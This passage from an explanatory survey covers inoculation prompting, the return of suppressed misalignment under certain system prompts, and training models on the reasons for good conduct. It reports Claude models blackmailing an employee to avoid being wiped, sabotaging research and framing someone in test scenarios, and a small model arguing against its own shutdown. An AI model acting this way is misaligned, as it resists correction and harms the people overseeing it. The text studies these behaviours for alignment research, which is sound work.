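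plus a constant that is the same for every response to x. With the instruction in the prompt, π₀(y | x, C_s) takes the place of π₀(y | x, C₀), and the reward left to learn from is

r′ = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, C_s)] = r − βA,

again up to a constant.

Suppose all responses that show the unwanted pattern, treated as one, have a probability of 0.1 without the prompt and 0.5 in the training data. Then r = β log 5, or about 1.61β. If the prompt raises their probability to 0.5, A is also log 5, and r′ is 0. Responses without the pattern then have a probability of 0.5 both with the prompt and in the training data, so their reward is 0 too, and the data favours neither kind.

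| Probability of the pattern with the prompt | A | Reward left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a placebo) | 0 | 1.61β |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.51β |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.08 | −0.47β |

In the last row, the prompt makes the model produce the pattern more often than it appears in the data, so training makes the model less likely to produce it. Wichers and colleagues saw one such case in a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini.

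An inoculation prompt s is part of the input, so it changes the likelihood to p(Y | X, s, θ). In the first section's Bayesian formula, an explanation instead raised the prior probability of the causal rule. With an inoculation prompt, the initial parameters already predict the pattern because the input includes an instruction to produce it, so the labels give less support to parameters that produce the pattern without that instruction.

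The derivation covers only what the model has left to learn while the instruction is present. To predict its behaviour afterwards, Wichers and colleagues assume that the change without the instruction is a fraction k of the change with it. In the example, a prompt that raises the pattern's probability to 0.5 leaves no change to carry over, so the probability at test time stays at 0.1. With a placebo, training has to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, so the probability at test time is 0.5 if k is 1 and 0.3 if k is 0.5. In the experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most of the traits they measured.

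The same experiment shows that a prompt can suppress more than the unwanted feature. When the training responses were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training kept the model from becoming brief but let it become playful. When they were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. So a good inoculation prompt has to produce the spurious pattern without also producing what the trainers want the model to learn. The ambiance prompts do this fairly well, since knowing that ambiance goes with high scores doesn't help a model interpret a complaint about the sushi.

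Bhalla and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B. They altered 5% of its training data to teach it traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, and inoculation prompts substantially reduced most of them. This result supports the method more than the formula, because they did not check whether the size of A predicted the size of the reduction. Wichers and colleagues' correlations come closer to testing that.

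### The effect of changing the prompt

If k is well below 1, any fixed sentence in the training prompts will make the model show less of whatever it learned, wanted or not, once the sentence is removed. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines this possibility in seven settings from the two original papers.

Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. When the researchers used many different phrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that the model couldn't tie what it learned to one fixed sentence, the wanted trait usually returned, but the unwanted one often did too. With insecure code, these varied phrasings removed the benefit of inoculation entirely. Irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise," also suppressed some traits in most of the experiments. When the traits were Spanish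 and capitals, however, irrelevant prompts made both carry over better to new questions, which a simple account in terms of k does not predict.

The post concludes that part of the reported benefit comes from merely changing the prompt, but that its results can't show how much. Each result comes from a single training run, and the post doesn't cover the ambiance reviews, where the evidence against this objection is fairly good. There, the prompts about food and shoe size also disappeared at test time, but they worked much less well.

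A second objection in the post is that some prompts tell the model to do exactly what the training responses do. The model then has nothing left to learn, and a score that looks like selective learning may only mean that training had no effect. This also can't fully explain the ambiance result, because the inoculated model did much better than the initial one and so must have learned something useful. It might partly explain why the prompt with exact scores did slightly worse, since that prompt revealed more of the answer.

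### How the pattern comes back

Inoculation reduces a pattern in ordinary use, but the model can still produce it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models behaved well without a system prompt, but harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led them to give misaligned answers that neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code gave. Tan and colleagues had already found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could have this effect.

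In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to answer as Hitler when a question contained a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the models gave his name as their own 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. But with the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". These rates varied widely between models. A different inoculation prompt did better, and the persona came back only under very similar wording.

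Most of this training used responses that another model had written. When GPT-4.1 trained on false answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, harmless and opposite prompts no longer caused misalignment. The exact inoculation prompt still caused misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own responses. But training on its own responses did not reliably help a second model, Qwen3-32B.

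It is hard to tell from its wording why a sentence about secure code should bring back misalignment. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the model's hidden states. They used inoculation prompts while fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on bad advice in five areas. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

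They then tried a range of other system prompts. For each prompt, they measured how close the model's internal state just before it began to answer was to its average state on the training examples. For comparison, they used a separate model to measure how similar the prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt. They repeated the procedure with models inoculated against capital letters. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with how often the suppressed behaviour returned.

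| Behaviour and model size | Similarity of internal states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity was not a useful predictor for capitals, which makes sense because an instruction to avoid capitals is close in wording and topic to one that demands them. Kwon and colleagues note that their results are correlational. The internal state may cause the behaviour to return, or it may only reflect that the model is about to show it. Some of the prompts also asked outright for bad advice, so part of the effect may just be the model following instructions.

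Still, the internal measure fits the other evidence on how these prompts affect models. "You are Bob" doesn't mention Spanish, but it worked against Spanish because the model had learned to respond to it by speaking Spanish. The placebo failed even though it closely resembled a prompt that worked. The wording matters because of what it makes the model do, which a person can't always predict by reading it. Trainers therefore have to test the wording on the model, whether they want to choose an inoculation prompt or find out which prompts undo the inoculation.

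These studies of returning behaviour concern misalignment, a persona and capital letters, so they may not apply in the same way to a spurious feature of the input. The evidence from the ambiance reviews is mixed. When Wichers and colleagues told the trained models at test time that ambiance goes with higher scores, the inoculated model was less accurate than the one trained without inoculation, so it had kept the ability to use the wrong feature. But when they told the models that reviews can have any score "regardless of category", accuracy rose slightly with most of the training prompts, so in that case, at least, an instruction with the opposite meaning did not bring back the reliance on ambiance.

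## Teaching language models the reasons for their behaviour

Inoculation prompts are for trainers who have to use faulty responses. If trainers can write new responses, they can include the reasons for good conduct in them.

Demonstrations of good conduct alone don't determine which rule a model learns. Suppose that in every training transcript, an AI system that manages a company's email finds an opportunity to sabotage a rival system and declines it. A model can fit these transcripts equally well by learning not to deceive the people it works for, to decline when an opportunity is unusually blatant, or to decline when someone would probably discover the sabotage. These rules lead to different behaviour only in situations the transcripts don't cover, such as a routine coding task in which nobody would notice cheating. The causal feature here is the consideration that the trainers want the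 decision to depend on. Adding "because this would deceive the people I work for" to the responses favours the rule against deception, provided the model interprets the words as the trainers do.

### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to teach its Claude models the reasons for their behaviour. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe the model, and it can try to save itself by blackmailing the employee. Two other tests give the model opportunities to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the models could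 not have read about them.

The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios. They first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined the opportunity. They generated a second set of transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they removed before training. The best instruction told the model to oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The model also declined in these transcripts, but wrote more about its ethical obligations.

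In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The response leaves that decision to people who know the grid, explains why they should make it, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour, average of three tests |
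|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. (The result for advice is zero in the post's introduction, but a later comparison implies about 1%.) The researchers turned off the model's separate thinking, so the reasoning in all these transcripts is part of the visible response. In the terms used earlier, the explanations were targets, and at test time the model could also use any reasons it had just written as input.

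Anthropic also ran a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, in which the model trained on advice did best. The models trained on test-like scenarios did worse, even the one trained on 85 million tokens, with ethical reasoning in the responses. Stating reasons was therefore not enough for the broadest improvement, and the variety of situations probably mattered too. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to the model's reinforcement learning tasks. This made the model improve faster on the test scenarios, even without added reasons.

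### What changed besides the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in training data matter more than the actions. Their main evidence is the drop from 15% to 3%, but the two sets of transcripts differ in more than their reasons. In an example from the better set, the model plans to finish its assigned work, document the situation, object to the flawed criterion people are using to judge it and go through proper channels. Another model could learn this procedure without learning the ethics behind it. The ordinary refusals also contained some reasons. In the published example, the model declines to sabotage a rival because that "would compromise my integrity".

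The advice data raise a similar problem. Claude first drafted each response under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the response with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. A model trained on the drafts without this rewriting had a misalignment rate of 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The drafts presumably contained reasons too. The rewriting may have improved those reasons, but it may also have improved the advice or removed some bad suggestions. Separating these effects would require training a model on rewritten advice with the reasons removed.

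The researchers report in an appendix that the misalignment rate fell further when they placed well-behaved responses after a system prompt that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This is the reverse of an inoculation prompt. The prompt makes the good response less likely, so A is negative in the previous section's formula, and the model has more to learn from the same response even though the reasons in it stay the same.

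These tests also measure conduct rather than reliance on a known causal feature. A model might stop blackmailing people because it has learned to care about deception, or because it has learned to recognise tests. The result on the broader assessment makes the second explanation less plausible for the advice data, which don't resemble the tests. But Anthropic built the training data, the tests and the models, and Kutasov and colleagues call for replication at other laboratories.

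### A small independent test

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the same idea on small Qwen models. In their simplest experiment, the model learned from 150 worked maths problems, each with its final answer in a box. These data are confounded, because "box the answers to maths problems" and "box every answer" both fit them perfectly. Questions about topics such as gifts and food then showed which rule the model had learned.

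In some versions, the researchers began every training response with the same sentence. The model also learned to write this sentence, so the sentence could affect the rest of the answer at test time.

| Sentence at the start of each training response | Answers in a box, questions outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, without training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
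| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other filler sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The statement about boxes made the model adopt the broader rule almost completely. The third row shows that the model didn't need direct training on the boxed answers, probably because it tends to act consistently with what it has just written. But a sentence that doesn't mention boxes produced 52 of the 84 points gained. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this, but suggest that the sentence may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer.

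The statement is also a weak example of a reason because, as de la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge, it gives a rule without explaining why anyone should follow it. They therefore ran a second experiment with fuller reasons, in which GPT-4.1 wrote advice that took animal welfare into account. As a control, GPT-4.1 rewrote the advice, keeping the recommendations but replacing the moral reasons with practical ones. For example, one rewritten response still recommended moving a harmless spider outdoors, but to avoid a mess rather than to spare the spider. Models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the practical ones.

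This control is closer to the one the Anthropic experiments lack, because it keeps the recommended actions the same. However, a language model scored the answers on how much concern they expressed, so a model trained on text about animal suffering can score well by writing more such text, without changing the actions it recommends. The experiment therefore shows that the reasons carried over to new questions, but not that they changed what the model would do.

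Reasons can strengthen bad behaviour in the same way. In a third experiment, the more explicitly the training responses argued for the model's own continued operation, the more the model argued against shutdown in 36 test scenarios. In one scenario, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration and kept recommending that the university leave it running, although the user had repeatedly asked for a short note and no sales pitch. The control was weaker in this experiment because the altered responses still argued for keeping the system running and removed only the system's personal stake.

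The results also depend on which model writes the reasons. When GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote them, the small models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60%. When each small model rewrote the reasons itself, accuracy fell only to between 67% and 69%, but the trained behaviour was weaker than with GPT-4.1's text.

Another experiment separates the effect of reasoning from that of the answers that follow it. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's responses, then restored the prompt at test time. Misalignment was 18.4% when the other model had answered without reasoning. When it had reasoned first, misalignment was 3.1% if the training data included both the reasoning and the final answers, and 6.3% if they included only the final answers. Most of the improvement therefore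 didn't require training on the reasoning text. Answers written after reasoning may differ from other answers in ways that matter for training, and the same could be true of Anthropic's better transcripts.

A model can also receive the principles at test time instead of remembering them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to reason over principles in their prompts. It reports that these models followed new principles better than models with an ordinary system prompt, including in finance and medicine, which the training had not covered.

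### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on reasons before it learned to hold conversations. They continued training a base model, which has learned only to predict text, on documents about the constitution written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories about AI systems that follow the constitution. The narration could describe a character's reasons and inner state as well as its actions. They then taught the model to respond to users by training it on a small set of ordinary conversations.

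Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the material was designed around blackmail. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

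The researchers think that Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as an AI system in science fiction would. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the documents work by changing how the model predicts AI systems in general will behave.

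But this account does not require the model to learn any reasons. Stories in which an AI system behaves well, with no reasons given, might change the model's expectations just as much, and Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might be enough. The comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the documents can't show whether the reasons matter. A better control would be a model trained on stories with the same events but no account of the characters' reasons.

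De la Fuente and Conmy provide some outside evidence that documents make trained behaviour more durable. They tested two released versions of Qwen3-32B, both trained on responses based on a philosophical text about impermanence. One had first been trained on documents about that text. When they trained both versions further on unrelated harmless examples, the one without documents lost up to 88% of its improvement on misalignment tests, compared with up to 39% for the other. Each figure comes from a single run, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasons from that of the documents' other content either.

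### "Claude" and "you"

*Teaching Claude Why* suggests that models don't always learn what such texts are meant to teach. After training on the documents, the model answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. The difference remained when the later training included high-quality conversations about the model's values, and the researchers also found it in Claude Opus 4.5.

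In the documents, "Claude" was meant to refer to the model being trained on them. The model seems to have learned some of the content as information about a character with that name, without fully applying it to itself. A person who reads "Claude opposes deception" in a job description can infer "so I should oppose deception", but a language model can predict every word of the documents without making that inference. Models that knew the constitution better still tended to blackmail less. However, the models that had seen more text tended to do better on both, so this correlation doesn't show that knowledge of the constitution changed their behaviour.

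The researchers also converted each set of documents into conversations in which a user asked about Claude's values and the assistant answered with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents, and mainly learns from conversations how an assistant uses them. If a conversation contains an unfamiliar fact, the model may learn that the fact is true, or it may learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. Either lesson would improve its predictions of the training text. The second would be a clear example of a model drawing the wrong lesson from true statements, but this explanation is only a hypothesis. The documents may have worked better simply because their format resembled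 pretraining. If the hypothesis is right, training on unfamiliar facts in conversations should also make a model invent more answers about other obscure subjects.

### Testing a model's own explanations

A model that gives the right reason may not be using it. Some of the benchmark studies found that training a model to explain its answers can make it more robust, but this doesn't show that its explanations are faithful, meaning that they name what influenced the answer.

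Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested this by inserting an adjective or adverb into a problem. They recorded whether the insertion changed the model's answer, and whether the explanation of the new answer mentioned the inserted word. Let D be 1 if the answer changed, and M be 1 if the explanation mentioned the word. An earlier measure, the counterfactual test, was

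CT = P(M = 1 | D = 1),

the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model can score perfectly by repeating the whole problem in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore used the correlation

phi-CCT = corr(M, D),

which is high only if explanations mention influential words more often than others. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer. The explanations mention 12 of these and 16 of the other 80. CT is then 0.6, but phi-CCT is only about 0.36, because many mentions are of words that made no difference. A related measure, CCT, replaces D with the size of the change in the model's probabilities for the possible answers. The simpler phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT across the experiments, compared with 6% for CT.

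Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on e-SNLI and two sets of commonsense problems. Larger models gave more faithful explanations. Instruction-trained models were not clearly more faithful than models that imitated human explanations, and many of the differences between them came from explanation length. Longer explanations mentioned more of the influential words but also more of the uninfluential ones.

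Siegel and colleagues caution that these tasks may have one natural solution, which both people and capable models use. A model that has learned to write plausible explanations would then also give faithful ones, even without access to how it reached its answer. They suggest testing models on tasks with several plausible solutions, as is the case with confounded data. The measure also misses synonyms and counts a word as mentioned even if it is described as irrelevant.

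### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

If a model's explanations don't match its behaviour, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, used reinforcement learning to do both. The model describes how it handles a kind of request and, in a separate context, responds to a particular request of that kind. A score φ measures how well the description fits the response, and the loss is

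L = λ L_behaviour + (1 − λ) L_explanation.

The first part rewards responses that fit the model's description, and the second rewards descriptions that fit its responses. Setting λ to 0 trains only the explanations, and setting it to 1 trains only the behaviour.

The researchers first tested explanation training on imaginary coins. The model learned to generate sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. It also learned to state that probability for half of the coins, but could infer it only from the sequences for the rest. The researchers scored each stated probability by calculating how likely it made the model's own sequence, then taking the logarithm. For example, if the model produces seven heads in ten flips, stating 0.7 scores −6.1 and stating 0.5 scores −6.9.

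Pres and colleagues used 40 of the remaining coins for this training and kept ten for testing. On those ten, R², which is 1 when stated and observed probabilities match perfectly, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had directly learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins did about as well on the test coins, at 0.62.

They then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and requests that it might refuse. The model stated a rule for each category, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and a group of language-model judges scored whether its responses followed the rule. For testing, another model, Gemini, read each rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Gemini also predicted Llama's responses to a fixed set of borderline requests, with and without the rule. If its accuracy was a₁ with the rule and a₀ without it, the gain was

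(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

The last column of the table shows how often Llama complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Training | Refused when the rule implied refusal | Gain in prediction | HarmBench failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Explanations only | 92% | 0.81 | below 15% |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% |

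Explanation training made the rules much more useful for predicting refusals. Behaviour training made the model safer but left the rules vague, and Gemini predicted refusals better without them. Behaviour training also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%, a considerable drawback, though Pres and colleagues describe it as small.

The stated rule did not always cause the improvement in behaviour. For comparison, Pres and colleagues trained a model with a judge that scored its responses without seeing a rule, and this model did slightly better than the 62% in the table. They suggest that the model may already have had some usable knowledge of its own principles, and that a written rule sometimes narrowed that knowledge.

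Explanations can also match behaviour simply because they are vague. Without precautions, models tended to adopt the rule "be safe" for everything, which fits almost any response but predicts little. Pres and colleagues had a similar problem with Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every training request. The data then contained no refusals that could distinguish a precise rule from a vague one, so the researchers recommend including requests on both sides of each rule's boundary.

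A rule can predict a model's responses well without identifying the feature the model uses. If every discriminatory request in the test also contains an insult, "I refuse discrimination" and "I refuse insults" predict the same responses. Distinguishing the two rules would require a deconfounded test, in which some requests are discriminatory or insulting but not both.

### Explanations that follow a model's behaviour

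*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by removing a cue the model might have used. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers removed the hint, recorded whether the answer changed, and trained the model to predict this, for example by stating that its answer would change to B without the hint. The hint is a spurious feature, and a correct prediction shows whether the model relied on it in that case.

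Training on these explanations can change the model's behaviour, so that explanations of its original behaviour become out of date. To limit this, Guo and colleagues used the loss

L = L_explanation + λ KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour).

The second term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary questions, but some changes still occurred. The researchers looked at cases where the original explanation no longer matched the trained model's behaviour. In these cases, the model's explanation could match the labels from its training, its current behaviour, or neither.

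The model's explanations favoured its current behaviour in 79% of these disagreements in the hint task. They did so in 82% in a second task, which tested whether the model judged users more kindly when they told a story about themselves, and in 63% in a third, which tested whether a user's stated role affected refusals. The model had never trained on explanations of its current behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

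Guo and colleagues think that training led the model to use some of the same internal computation for answering and for explaining. They transplanted internal states from one hint question to another and measured the effect on the answer and the explanation. Changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence than a match between the two outputs, because it comes from intervening inside the model.

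The labels didn't have to come from the same model, but they had to fit its behaviour reasonably well. When the researchers kept regenerating labels during training and made some of them wrong, explanations tracked the model's own behaviour only if at least about 70% of the labels were right. Labels from a Llama model agreed with Qwen's original explanations only 53% of the time and still produced the effect, but the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of its current behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates suggested that agreement with the labels isn't the only important factor.

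The model's explanations also covered behaviour it had learned from other training data. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions that contained hints, without explaining those answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint 90.5% of the time on these questions and 79.8% on new ones.

Each model trained on explanations of a single kind of cue, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It had to report whether a known cue mattered, but not find an unknown one among many features. The training also wasn't meant to make the model stop using the hint, and the penalty works against this by keeping the model close to its original answers, including those it gave only because of the hint.
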